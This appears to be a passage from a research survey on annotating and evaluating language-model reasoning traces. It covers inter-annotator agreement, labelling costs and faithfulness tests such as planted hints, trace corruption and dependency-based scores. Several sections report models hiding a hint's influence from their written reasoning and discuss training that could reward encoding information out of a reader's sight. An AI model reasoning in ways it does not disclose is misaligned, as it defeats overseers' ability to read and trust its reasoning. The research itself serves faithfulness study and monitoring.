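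An alpha of 0.919 for links means that the annotators mostly drew the same ones. Raw agreement would not show this, because at ReasoningFlow's usual density only 2–3% of step pairs would have a link. Two annotators could draw completely different links and still agree on about 95% of pairs, but their alpha would be close to zero. With links this rare, alpha is also roughly comparable to the F1 score for labelled links. The best LLM annotator had an F1 of 0.646 on links, so it probably fell well short of the human annotators' agreement.

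Lee and colleagues write that no earlier scheme had a similar check, but their comparison table lists one for both PARC and Thought Anchors.

#### What counts as a match

Roytburg and colleagues show how much the definition of a match can matter. They ask whether four suggested approaches in a row count as four cases of backtracking, one, or none. Annotators who answer differently will rarely give the same count, even if they agree about which traces contain a lot of backtracking. If one annotator counts 1, 2 and 3 cases in three traces and another counts 4, 8 and 12, their counts never match but their rank correlation is perfect. Such annotators disagree partly about where one step ends and the next begins. The other studies of steps in the table avoid this disagreement by giving annotators passages that are already cut, so their figures don't measure agreement on where to cut.

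In Wang and colleagues' study, a step could have two labels. If one student chose "retrieval" and the other chose "retrieval" and "comparison", the strict test counts this as a complete disagreement and the looser test counts it as a complete agreement. Neither seems right, and a version of alpha that gives partial credit would fall in between. The looser kappa is also slightly too high. It is so close to raw agreement that it implies chance agreement of only about 1%, but a quarter of the labels in the training data are retrieval and 16% are self-verification. Two annotators who each picked one label at random, in proportion to how often each label appears in that data, would match about 13% of the time. That would lower the looser kappa from 0.83 to about 0.81, and the correction would be larger if the students often chose two labels.

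The number of labels also affects the statistics. Wang and colleagues compared their automatic pipeline with DeepSeek-Chat, first on the 15 labels and then on four broader groups. The share of identical labels rose from 36% to 48%, but kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.29 because it discounts chance matches, which are more common when there are fewer labels. The comparison was not independent, since the pipeline itself used labels proposed by DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-4o. Compared directly, those two models gave identical labels to only 28% of steps.

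Ozeki and colleagues raised agreement by changing the labels after annotation. Their annotators often disagreed over whether a trace was "formal" or "mixed". In one trace, the model considers whether "you ought to recycle the bottle" implies "you ought to recycle the bottle or incinerate it at home". It cites the logical rule that supports the inference but rejects the inference because burning plastic is harmful. One annotator labelled this everyday reasoning and the other mixed.

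The annotators had also noted whether each trace contained explicit logical, everyday or uncertain language. When Ozeki and colleagues rebuilt the labels from these notes, kappa rose from 0.29 to 0.48 for the reasoning model but only from 0.15 to 0.19 for the non-reasoning model. They conclude that annotators of the reasoning model's traces mostly saw the same signals but disagreed about how to combine them. This is plausible, but 34 traces per model is a small sample. They also saw the disagreements before deciding how to rebuild the labels, and they did not collect new annotations to test the result.

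#### Who the annotators are compared with

In the study by Jeong and colleagues, GPT-5's kappa of 0.715 is higher than the 0.666 among the human annotators, but this doesn't show that GPT-5 labels better than a person, because the two scores measure different kinds of agreement. The 0.666 is for agreement between individuals, while the 0.715 is for GPT-5's agreement with a majority vote, which removes some individual mistakes. A fair comparison would measure each person against a majority of the others. In 20 of the 84 passages, GPT-5's label differed from the majority's or there was no majority.

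#### Single labels and averages

Some studies only need averages, which can be stable even when single labels are not. Roytburg and colleagues had two other Gemini models relabel the full set of traces that Gemini 2.5 Flash had labeled. On whether a trace contained any backtracking, kappa between Flash and the consensus of the other two ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the dataset. But when 12 reasoning models were ranked by how much they backtracked, Flash's rankings correlated at 0.92 with the consensus rankings. A study that compares models could rely on these rankings, but picking out individual traces would require better labels.

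Wang and colleagues make a similar argument. They use the labels only to estimate how often one kind of step follows another, and the resulting tables differ by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points per entry between LLM annotators. With 15 possible next labels, the average entry is 6.7%, so these differences are 15–20% of the average entry.

Averaging also cancels errors only when they point in different directions. If an annotator consistently reads a label too broadly, adding more traces makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

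### One failure category under different instructions

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, gives the most detailed account of how this can happen. The study began as an attempt to find how models fail. Its main category was Compositional Collapse, in which a model notices a required part of a problem and then drops or misuses it. For example, if the pens question also mentioned a £1 charge for a bag, a model might write "there is a £1 charge for the bag" and then answer £8.

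Twelve models answered school mathematics problems in eleven languages, which gave 2,316 usable records. The problems have only eight structures, repeated with different numbers and translations, so the records are less varied than a reader might expect from their count. An LLM annotator, Claude Sonnet 5, received each question, the correct answer and the model's output. It judged whether the model's answer was correct and quoted any evidence for each type of failure.

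#### The order of the tests

A program then gave each failure a single label by testing the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first one with evidence. It checked for Collapse first, before Reasoning Drift, in which the early steps are correct and a later step introduces an error that spreads. With this procedure, Collapse was the most common failure in all twelve models.

The most common failure category depended on the order in which the program tested the categories. Of 1,546 failures, 775 had evidence for more than one category, and in 761 of those the categories were exactly Collapse and Drift. The program assigned nearly all of these 761 to whichever of the two it tested first. Testing Drift first made it the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across all six possible orders, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, and it was the most common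 category in only three of the orders.

The evidence was the same in these versions, so even perfect agreement about it would not have prevented the problem, which came from forcing one label onto failures that fitted two. Beesetty instead reports the share of failures with any evidence of Collapse, which does not depend on the order and ranges from 50.0% to 90.2% across the models. Step labels can have the same problem. For example, the shares reported in Thought Anchors may depend on which label was kept for sentences with several.

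#### Agreement on the answer but not the category

Beesetty next asked native speakers, one for each language, to review 179 outputs. They judged whether each answer was right and, if it was wrong, whether the output showed the Collapse pattern, which their instructions described in plain language without naming it. They agreed with Claude almost perfectly on correctness, with a kappa of 0.932. On Collapse, kappa was 0.093 across the 142 outputs they had judged incorrect.

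| | Reviewer: Collapse | Reviewer: not Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: Collapse | 38 | 56 |
| Claude: not Collapse | 14 | 34 |

Claude and the reviewers agreed about Collapse on 50.7% of these outputs, when chance alone would give 45.7%. Agreement was also low by AC1, at 0.015. Claude found Collapse in 66.2% of the outputs and the reviewers found it in 36.6%, so the pooled labels were close to evenly split and the low kappa was not caused by one label dominating.

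These figures could mean that the category was too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or that Claude applied it differently from the reviewers. Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language label the same 142 outputs without seeing the earlier labels. The new reviewers marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, their kappa with the original reviewers was 0.659, while Claude's kappa was 0.074 with the original reviewers and 0.094 with the new ones. People could therefore apply the category fairly consistently. Counting all the unclear cases as Collapse would lower the kappa between the two groups of reviewers to 0.467, which is still far above Claude's.

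#### The effect of the instructions

Claude and the reviewers received different instructions. Claude's definition included parts of a problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the reviewers' covered only parts it had noticed. Claude also had to look for evidence of every failure type in every output, which may encourage an annotator to find something. The reviewers answered one yes-or-no question, and only they saw a worked example. Claude was also told to judge against the correct answer.

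Beesetty then gave Claude the reviewers' instructions word for word. On the 106 outputs where Claude and both groups of reviewers gave a definite answer, Claude's kappa with the new reviewers was 0.636, compared with 0.147 under its original instructions. Claude now found Collapse in 44.3% of outputs, close to the reviewers' rates. The kappa between Claude's two sets of labels was only 0.197, although the same model produced both.

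Most of the gap therefore came from the instructions, not from the model being unable to apply the category. The experiment changed all the instructions at once, so it cannot show which difference mattered most. The reviewers and Claude had also seen the same example, which may have led them all to the same narrow reading. Another example might have led them to agree just as well on a different set of outputs.

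A second LLM annotator might not have revealed the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using Claude's original instructions, had a kappa of 0.333 with Claude but no more than 0.090 with either group of reviewers. This matters for studies that use several models as a check. For example, *STOP* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to label steps as exploration, verification, backtracking, clarification or conclusion, and reports that its findings were consistent under both. Both models used the same prompt, so they may have shared any misreading it encouraged. Comparing a sample of the labels with human labels would be a better test.

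#### A fault in the problems

Some of the disagreement came from faulty translations. In one problem, a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese versions leave out the spots. The reference answer was still 89%, although the translated text supports 11%. Claude labelled 27 of 32 outputs that gave this second answer as Collapse because it judged them against the reference answer. The original reviewers labelled four of the 32 as Collapse, and the new reviewers labelled eight.

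Claude found Collapse 1.81 times as often as the original reviewers. Without the round of problems that contained this fault, the ratio fell to 1.17, which would look acceptable in a study that reported only totals. But kappa rose only to 0.180, because Claude and the reviewers often found Collapse in different outputs.

This is a small study of one category, and its labels apply to whole failed answers instead of single steps, so its numbers should not be applied to schemes such as ReasoningFlow. The checks that take less work are still useful for those schemes, especially reversing the order of any tests and asking a second person to label the cases on which a person and a model disagree. Without the second person's labels, Beesetty would have blamed the category for the disagreements.

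### What agreement leaves open

Agreement between two annotators shows that others can reproduce a label from the same text and instructions, but not that the label describes what the model did, because neither annotator saw the model's computation. For example, if annotators were told to label every step that begins with "Wait" as a check, they would agree perfectly and kappa would be 1, even though some of those steps might be a stylistic habit that has no effect on the answer.

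The same is true of labels that need more judgement. Annotators might all agree that "Wait, check: 12 / 3 = 4, yes" is a check, and that would correctly describe the text. But if the model's answer was already fixed at £8 and would not have changed had the calculation given a different result, the step did not work as a check. Adding annotators would not reveal this, because they would all be reading the same words. Jacovi and Goldberg reject human ratings as a test of faithfulness for the same reason.

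Low agreement is still a problem when testing labels against the model. For example, a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the model's internal activations, might fail to predict which steps are checks. That failure is some evidence that the model does not represent checking in a form the probe can read if annotators agree on the checks, but if they disagree on a third of the steps, the labels may be too noisy to predict.

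High agreement does not guarantee that the test will succeed. Lee and colleagues report that their links, which have the highest agreement in the table, do not reflect the causal dependencies they measured between steps. Jeong and colleagues' labels have lower agreement, but probes of the model's internal activity could still tell the operations apart. The two studies tested different things, so they do not show that less reliable labels are better, but they do show that an agreement score cannot replace an experiment on the model.

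## What does each kind of data cost to produce?

A free-form trace costs only as much as running the model. Anything researchers add to it costs extra, and the price depends mostly on who or what does the work. People can write reasoning themselves or label a model's steps, a language model can do the labelling, or researchers can rerun the original model to see which steps affect its answer. Published prices range from half a cent for one automatic judgement of a trace to $20,000 for one story with its author's reasoning written out.

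### People writing reasoning: the Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, announced the Visible Thoughts Project. MIRI hypothesized that training language models to produce "visible thoughts" would make them easier to understand. To test this, it wanted a large set of text adventures, in which a player types actions and a dungeon master describes what happens next. Language models could already run such games with modest success, and MIRI thought an introspective author could write down why they chose each new line.

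Authors had to write the dungeon master's thoughts as well as the story. In MIRI's example, the player's character hears a shout at a school of magic. Before writing the roommate's reply, the author notes that the roommate recognises the voice of a fire mage, does not know that the mage is attacking a zombie, and will worry about a fire. The roommate then says he hopes the mage isn't about to burn the school down. MIRI wanted thoughts that helped produce the story, not explanations added afterwards. If a model learned to write this way, researchers could change a thought and see whether the story changed.

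MIRI estimated that one complete story, or run, would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, and take a skilled author two months. A step here is a full exchange between player and dungeon master, much longer than a step in a model's trace. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs, which is $20 a step or just under 7 cents a word. It offered a further $1 million to anyone who could produce 100 more, which is $10 a step. In March 2023, $10 a step became the standard rate for new runs. Most of this money paid for reasoning, since MIRI expected each step to have about 250 words of thoughts and only about 50 words of story.

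MIRI also paid applicants $100 to read the guidelines and write six to eight trial steps, then $50 for five more steps if the first batch was promising. Reviewers gave feedback on both batches before MIRI offered a contract.

MIRI had accepted a partial run by January 2022, but it stopped recruiting writers in October 2023 and closed the project in May 2024. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the project closed because MIRI had neither built the new type of dataset it hoped for nor found someone who could run an organisation to produce it. Machine learning had also changed, so a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful more than two years later. MIRI thanked "the many writers" but gave no number of finished runs, and it does not appear to have released a dataset. The real cost of a usable run is therefore unknown.

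MIRI did not say which developments it had in mind. One likely candidate is chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues published within months of the announcement. Writing a few worked examples for a prompt takes almost no time compared with two months of an author's work, but the model writes the resulting traces, while MIRI's runs would have been reference reasoning.

### People labelling a model's steps

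Labellers don't have to write the reasoning themselves, but they still have to understand what the model wrote. The best-known early example of this kind of data is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It contains about 800,000 human ratings of individual steps in model-written solutions to mathematics problems. OpenAI used them to train a model that scores each step of a solution.

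*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) covers much harder problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, and 52 hired annotators judged the 1,860 steps in them. Each solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, for a total of 510 hours, or about 16 minutes a step. At this speed, PRM800K's 800,000 labels would have taken more than 210,000 hours, or over 100 people working full time for a year. PRM800K must have needed far less time per label because its problems were easier, so one project's cost per step is a poor guide to another's budget.

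Pandit and colleagues do not report what the Hard2Verify annotators earned. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) uses $20 an hour to compare the costs of other labelling projects. At that rate, the Hard2Verify labels would have cost about $10,200, or $5.50 a step. The true cost was probably higher, since 35 of the 52 annotators had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field.

These annotators also had an easier job than people who label free-form traces. Pandit and colleagues told the models to mark the start and end of each step, and they discarded solutions with a few long, dense steps, so the annotators didn't have to divide the text into steps themselves. The solutions were finished proofs averaging nine steps, without the false starts and repeated checks of a long free-form trace.

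Ma and colleagues' own comparison covers agent traces, which record language models using tools and passing messages to one another. For the TRAIL dataset, one person spent about 35 minutes labelling each trace and four others spent 20 minutes each checking it. These 115 minutes would cost about $38 at $20 an hour. For the Who&When dataset, three experts spent 84.3 hours on 184 traces, which is 27.5 minutes a trace, or about $9.20 at the same rate. Checking took more than two-thirds of the time for TRAIL and about 40% for Hard2Verify, so a budget that covers only the first round of labels can be far too small.

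Developing the annotation scheme can also take a lot of work. For *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), a study of how models reason about programming tasks, the researchers went through 2,290 passages in four rounds to develop their labels, then used 92 more to test agreement. The main sample had 3,943 passages, so they used about 60 passages in preparation for every 100 in the main sample. Building labelling software adds more work. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers build a new labelling tool for every study of agent failures and then throw it away, and they offer a shared one.

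Some researchers save money by doing the labelling themselves. For *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the researchers trained together over several rounds, then corrected pre-filled labels. Correcting labels is quicker than starting from scratch, but it biases the final labels towards the pre-filled ones.

### Language models as annotators

An LLM annotator can be very cheap if it answers only one question about each trace. For *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge 10,276 traces, or just under half a cent each. The question was whether the trace acknowledged a hint in the prompt as a reason for the model's answer, and Claude answered yes or no. Young also used a free program that searches for 38 patterns of wording, such as "the professor suggested", but it misses acknowledgements worded in ways the patterns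 don't cover.

The price rises quickly when researchers want labels for steps or links. A competition trace of 456 steps, the average for QwQ-32B in ReasoningFlow, has 456 × 455 / 2 = 103,740 possible links. The table shows what labelling one such trace would cost at Young's price per judgement.

| What the annotator judges | Judgements | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trace | 1 | $0.005 |
| Each step separately | 456 | $2.17 |
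| Each possible link separately | 103,740 | $495 |

These figures are rough, because the price of a judgement depends on the model and on how much text it has to read. Lee and colleagues' pipeline avoids the expense in the last row by making only one query per step. At Young's price, the links for all 248,000 steps would have cost about $1,200. Each query is harder, though, because the annotator must search hundreds of earlier steps at once.

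Even judging a whole trace can cost much more than half a cent. Ma and colleagues cite an average of $1.80 a trace for MAST, a collection of agent traces in which OpenAI's o1 model looked for 14 types of failure. That is almost 400 times Young's price. The judge and the questions were different, so the gap doesn't show that agent traces are inherently that much more expensive to judge.

Harder problems also take longer to label, because models write more steps to solve them. Belkhiter and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini took about 0.85 seconds to label a step. One 14-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 14 steps for a school mathematics problem and 469 for an AIME problem. Labelling a trace therefore took about 12 seconds for the school problems and almost seven minutes for AIME, although researchers can shorten the wait by labelling many steps at once.

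*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) used the same small model, Qwen3-8B, to write 6,000 traces and to label them, with reasoning mode switched off for the labelling. Anyone with suitable hardware can do this without paying for each label. But then no independent reader labels the traces. If the model tends to write "let me verify" without verifying anything, it may also label those lines as checks.

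Cheap annotators can also bias the results. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 automatic graders against their expert labels and found that the weaker ones marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1 accepted 98% of the correct steps but also 86% of the incorrect ones. A researcher who relied on it would conclude that 93% of the steps were correct, while the experts accepted only 58%. With GPT-5, the best grader, the estimate would have been 64%.

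Researchers can avoid some of these errors by building problems whose intermediate answers they already know. Ma and colleagues made virtual escape rooms from small tasks, such as working out what a short program returns and adding the result to a thermometer reading. A program checks each action against the known answer, so labelling another trace takes almost no extra work once the environment exists. This works well for finding mistakes, but it can't be used to label a plan or an expression of doubt, which has no correct answer to compare it with. It also limits researchers to tasks they can build this way.

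### Running the model again

None of the methods so far tests whether a step affected the model's answer. To estimate that effect, researchers can have the model finish the trace many times, with and without the step, and compare the answers. For a trace of 300 steps, 50 samples at each step require 15,000 completions.

Each completion covers only the rest of the trace, on average about half of it, or 150 steps. The model therefore writes about 2.25 million steps to analyse a 300-step trace, which is 7,500 times its length. At 30 tokens a step, close to what Belkhiter and colleagues measured for AIME problems, this comes to 67.5 million tokens. If a million tokens cost $1, one trace would cost $67.50 and a hundred traces $6,750. A trace twice as long would cost four times as much, because it would need twice as many completions and each would be twice as long.

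Taking fewer samples saves money but makes the estimates less precise. If the model reaches a given answer about half the time, an estimate from 50 samples has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 10. A step that changes the probability by 5 points would be indistinguishable from sampling error. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, or 60,000 completions for the same trace.

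Alternatively, a researcher could test only some of the steps. Testing twenty steps with 50 samples each takes only 1,000 completions, but it may miss the most important step. Labels that are easy to produce could help the researcher choose which steps to test, if they are somewhat related to which steps matter.

### The deferred cost of free-form traces

Free-form traces are easy to collect but slow to read. *The Shape of Overthinking* collected 6,000 by running one small model 100 times on each of 60 problems. Belkhiter and colleagues report AIME traces of about 13,000 tokens. That is roughly 10,000 words, which takes about 40 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading 6,000 traces of that length would take 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work, not counting the time to label the steps.

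In practice, researchers read a sample, search for certain words or ask a language model to summarise the rest. Each shortcut involves decisions that an annotation scheme would make explicit. For example, a researcher who counts "Wait" to measure checking is using a scheme with one label and one rule, usually without testing whether anyone else would agree with it. The researcher has still decided what counts as a check, but readers of the study may find that decision harder to see.

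Researchers who leave traces unlabelled can later pay for labels only on the traces they need, and can label the same text again if they find a better scheme. Labels bought early may also go out of date. Ma and colleagues point out that traces and their typical errors reflect the models that produced them, so a new model calls for new traces and labels. Young's $49 job is easy to repeat for each new model, but few teams could repeat 500 hours of expert grading. Reference reasoning can last longer when its purpose is to show a correct solution, because the solution stays correct whichever model answers the question.

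## What counts as a faithful explanation for each kind of data?

Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as accuracy about the model's actual reasoning. Nobody has a separate record of that reasoning to compare with an explanation, so researchers test for something that should be true if the explanation is faithful, and what they can test depends on the kind of data.

| Kind of data | Usual test | The pens problem |
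|---|---|---|
| Free-form trace | Add a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the trace mentions it. | The prompt adds that a professor thinks the answer is £10. |
| Free-form trace | Cut or alter the trace, and see whether the answer changes. | Replace "4 × 2 = 8" with "4 × 2 = 9". |
| Fixed-format trace | Edit a field, and see whether the answer follows. | Change groups from 4 to 5, which implies £10. |
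| Labelled trace with a dependency graph | Measure how much each step depends on earlier steps that have no link to it. | See whether "So £8" depends on the check as well as on "4 × 2 = 8". |
| Reference reasoning | Compare the model's steps with a person's. This does not test faithfulness. | See whether the model also multiplies four groups by £2. |

These tests measure more than one property. Siegel and colleagues say an explanation has explanatory faithfulness if it matches the model's decision process. Causal faithfulness also requires the decision to depend on the written text. Suppose a model works out 12 / 3 = 4 and 4 × 2 = 8 internally while it reads the question, then writes those two lines. The lines have explanatory faithfulness because they describe its reasoning accurately, but they lack causal faithfulness because the model would have answered £8 without them.

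### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test for chains of thought in 2023. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) describes the test. The experimenter adds something to the prompt that pushes the model towards one answer, such as a suggestion from the user. If the answer changes and the trace doesn't mention what was added, the trace is unfaithful.

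Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), this kind of evaluation used six types of hint to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Young cites 39% as the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges hints, though such rates depend on how researchers score the traces.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran the test on three small Llama and Gemma models. They recorded each model's answer to a multiple-choice question, picked a different option at random, and added a line saying a Stanford professor thought that option was right. Other versions put the hint in metadata or marked the option with black squares. They kept only the questions where the model switched to the hinted answer. In every combination of model, dataset and hint, at least 80% of the traces failed the test.

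An LLM annotator labeled whether each trace mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. These errors nearly cancel in the total, so the 80% may be about right if the hand-checked traces were typical, but the label on any single trace is unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their later comparisons using only traces that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions did not change.

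A trace can pass a hint test without being faithful in other respects, because the test covers only the influence the experimenter planted. A trace can even pass by accident. Siegel and colleagues point out that an explanation that repeats the whole prompt will always mention the hint. They found a milder version of this problem when they inserted random adjectives and adverbs into questions and had Llama 2 70B generate an explanation before answering.

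| Dataset | Explanations that omitted a word which changed the answer | Correlation between a word's effect and its mention |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 37.2% | 0.304 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 28.8% | 0.038 |

Correlation is a better measure of faithfulness here than the rate of omissions, because it is higher when explanations leave out words that had no effect. The ECQA explanations have a lower rate of omissions, but they tend to repeat large parts of the question, so they mention inserted words whether or not those words had any effect.

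#### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that omits a hint may simply be incomplete, since any short text must leave out some of the model's computation. To test this, they sampled 128 traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one trace in a group of k would mention the hint. With the professor hint and groups of 16, the chance was close to 0.9 for the Gemma model and below 0.5 for the two Llama models. The chance increased with k, which they interpret as a sign of incompleteness.

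This evidence is weak, because the chance of at least one mention rises with k for any model that sometimes mentions the hint. If a model mentioned it in 13% of its traces, the chance for 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89. Someone who read a single trace would still have an 87% chance of seeing no mention. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the chance hardly rose for the metadata and black-square hints, so the increase can't just be luck. But the chance would also stay flat if the models almost never mentioned those hints.

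Their experiment on how the hint affects the answer is more informative. They took a trace that the model wrote after seeing the hint, but that didn't mention it, and placed it after the original question without the hint. If P is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then:

effect through the text = P(no hint, trace written with hint) − P(no hint, original trace)

direct effect = P(hint, original trace) − P(no hint, original trace)

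The professor hint's effect through the text was clearly different from zero for all three models on all three datasets, so the text contributed to the answer and was not just a justification for a choice that the model had already made. But for a larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, the effect through the text was negative with metadata hints, so the text pushed the model away from the hinted answer.

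This shows that a trace can pass on a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. Such a trace is useful for changing the answer by editing the text, but even if we call it incomplete, it doesn't help a reader find out whether the professor's opinion mattered.

### Cutting or corrupting the trace

Instead of adding something to the prompt, researchers can change the trace itself. Parcalabescu and Frank list four tests that Lanham and colleagues introduced in 2023:

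- cut the trace short and ask for the answer
- insert a mistake and have the model continue from there
- reword the beginning and have the model continue
- replace the whole trace with dots

Rewording should not change the answer, because the meaning is the same. The other changes should affect the answer if the model relies on what it wrote.

An unchanged answer has several possible explanations. The model may not need the trace, since many models could answer the pens question without working. Parcalabescu and Frank note that chain of thought only slightly improved accuracy in Lanham and colleagues' experiments, so the tests could not show whether the models relied on the trace or on the question. A model might also use the trace but correct the inserted mistake. If an experimenter changes "4 × 2 = 8" to "4 × 2 = 9", a model that corrects the error will still answer £8 and fail the test.

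A changed answer is easier to interpret, but it shows only that the answer depended on the text. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model could come to use words in ways people don't, either by accident or because training rewarded it for hiding information. Its answer would then depend on the text, but a person reading it in the ordinary way would misunderstand the reasoning.

Zaman and Srivastava show how often two tests of faithfulness disagree. They took traces that had failed the hint test and replaced them with dots. A trace passed this second test if the answer changed, which happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in 60% for Llama-3.2-3B with the black-square hint.

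They also used a test from *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), which changes the model instead of the text. Researchers train the model to forget the content of one step, then ask for the answer without any written reasoning. If the answer changes, the model was relying on that content. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces Zaman and Srivastava could test this way passed. The standard is lenient because a trace passes if forgetting any one of its steps changes the answer, so long traces have more chances to pass than short ones.

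### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of this kind measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they only compare a model's outputs with one another. Separate parts of a model could produce an answer and an explanation that happen to agree. A model could also use the same parameters for both and still contradict itself. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. As support, they ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks and found that the results differed widely.

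Parcalabescu and Frank propose CC-SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the prompt contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. For example, the score would fall if the "3" in the pens question strongly affected the answer but had little effect on the explanation. This gets closer to how the model processes the question, but they still class it as a measure of self-consistency.

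Siegel and colleagues reply that changing a prompt does reveal something about the model's reasoning. If an added word changes the probabilities of the answers, the model's reasoning depends on that word in that context, and researchers can check whether the explanation reflects this dependence. They add that looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a better test. A 2022 method used internal activations to detect when a model gave an answer that it internally represented as untrue, but later work found that the method often picked up unrelated features.

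The reply works for hint tests as long as researchers draw conclusions only about the planted influence, not the whole trace. The disagreement between tests is also weaker evidence than Parcalabescu and Frank suggest, because a test for omitted influences and a test for reliance on the text should give different results for some traces even if both work perfectly. To find out whether the tests work, researchers need traces whose faithfulness they can establish in some other way.

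### Editing a field or running a program

A fixed format can let researchers work out what the answer should become after they edit a trace. In the pens form, the total is the number of groups times the price per group, so changing the number of groups from 4 to 5 should change the answer from £8 to £10. If the model still answers £8, it did not follow the edited field. If it answers £12, it responded to the edit but not in the way the form implies. The experiments in *Breaking the Chain* use this approach.

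After editing one field, the experimenter has to decide what to do with the later ones. If the form now has groups = 5 but still has total = 8, a model that answers £8 may have copied the total. It is better to delete the total and have the model fill it in again. The question still describes 12 pens sold in threes, so a careful model might reject the edited value. The test can't distinguish a model that rejected the edit from one that never used the groups field.

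Lyu and colleagues avoided the problem in 2023 by having a Python interpreter compute the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank describe this approach as more likely to be faithful by construction. For the pens problem, the model might write `groups = 12 / 3` and then `total = groups * 2`. The interpreter can't use the model's memory or a professor's opinion, so the two lines fully explain how it reached 8. If `groups` were 5, it would always return 10.

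This guarantee does not cover how the model wrote the program. A model that remembered the answer could write any program that returns 8. A model that trusted the professor could write `groups = 5`, and the interpreter would return 10 with no trace of the professor's influence. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting that a method is "inherently interpretable" without testing it. Their example is attention weights, the numbers that set how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. Some researchers treated these as built-in explanations, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Researchers can take the program's final calculation as faithful, but they still need something like a hint test to study how the model wrote the program.

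### Measuring dependence on unlinked steps

When a model writes a step, it may rely on earlier steps that its dependency graph doesn't link to that step. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measures how much the model relies on these unlinked steps.

In their main experiments, the model writes numbered steps, each with a subgoal, some reasoning and a result. An LLM annotator, DeepSeek V4 Pro, then selects the supports for each step, a minimal complete set of earlier steps much like the one in ReasoningFlow. Liu and colleagues next have the original model predict the words of the step again in three contexts:

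- the question and all earlier steps
- the question and only the supports
- the question alone

At each token, they compare the model's probabilities across these contexts using KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical. They add up the results for all the tokens in the step:

D₁ = Σ KL(all earlier steps ‖ supports only)

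D₂ = Σ KL(supports only ‖ question alone)

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

D₂ measures how much the supports change the model's predictions, and D₁ measures how much the remaining steps then change them. Unfaithfulness is the share of the total change that doesn't come from the supports.

Suppose the step is "So £8" and its only support is "4 × 2 = 8". The table shows two invented cases and groups all tokens other than "8" into a single alternative.

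| | Probability of "8" from the question alone | With the support added | With all earlier steps | D₂ | D₁ | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The support has most of the effect | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.388 | 0.009 | 2% |
| The check has most of the effect | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.309 | 93% |

In the second case the model became confident only after checking the division, although the graph does not link the check to the answer.

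To score a whole trace, Liu and colleagues sum D₁ and D₂ over all the steps and the answer, then take the share. They also calculate inefficiency, the share of total dependence that belongs to steps with no path to the answer. In the pens trace, these would be the three checking steps. A trace can therefore be faithful but inefficient if the model follows its written steps but some of them don't lead to the answer.

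#### What the score can miss

The score measures only dependence on earlier steps, so it can't detect when the model recalls an answer from memory. If the model gives "8" a 99% probability in all three contexts, D₁ and D₂ are zero and the share is undefined. If they are tiny but not zero, the share could take almost any value. Replacing the trace with dots would show more clearly that the model didn't need it.

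The method also credits the supports first. If the same value appears in both a support and an unlinked step, D₂ includes the value's whole effect, even if the model read it from the unlinked step.

Other features could make the score too high. The supports-only prediction should average over everything the model might have written in the missing steps, but Liu and colleagues delete those steps instead. The gaps themselves could change the model's predictions and raise D₁. A step may also reuse wording from a step it isn't linked to, which counts as unfaithful even if its content doesn't depend on that step.

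#### Tests with hidden information

To validate the score, Liu and colleagues gave models private information in the prompt and told them not to reveal it. In one condition, they told the model that an expert had confirmed its original answer. In another, they gave it an outline of the subgoals from its original trace. They expected the confirmed answer to affect the final step and the outline to affect the whole trace. The results below are for Qwen3-30B, the largest of the five models they tested, on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that combine facts from Wikipedia.

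| Dataset | Unfaithfulness of | Original prompt | Answer confirmed | Outline given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Final answer | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| MATH | Whole trace | 17.7% | 17.2% | 18.9% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | Final answer | 2.9% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
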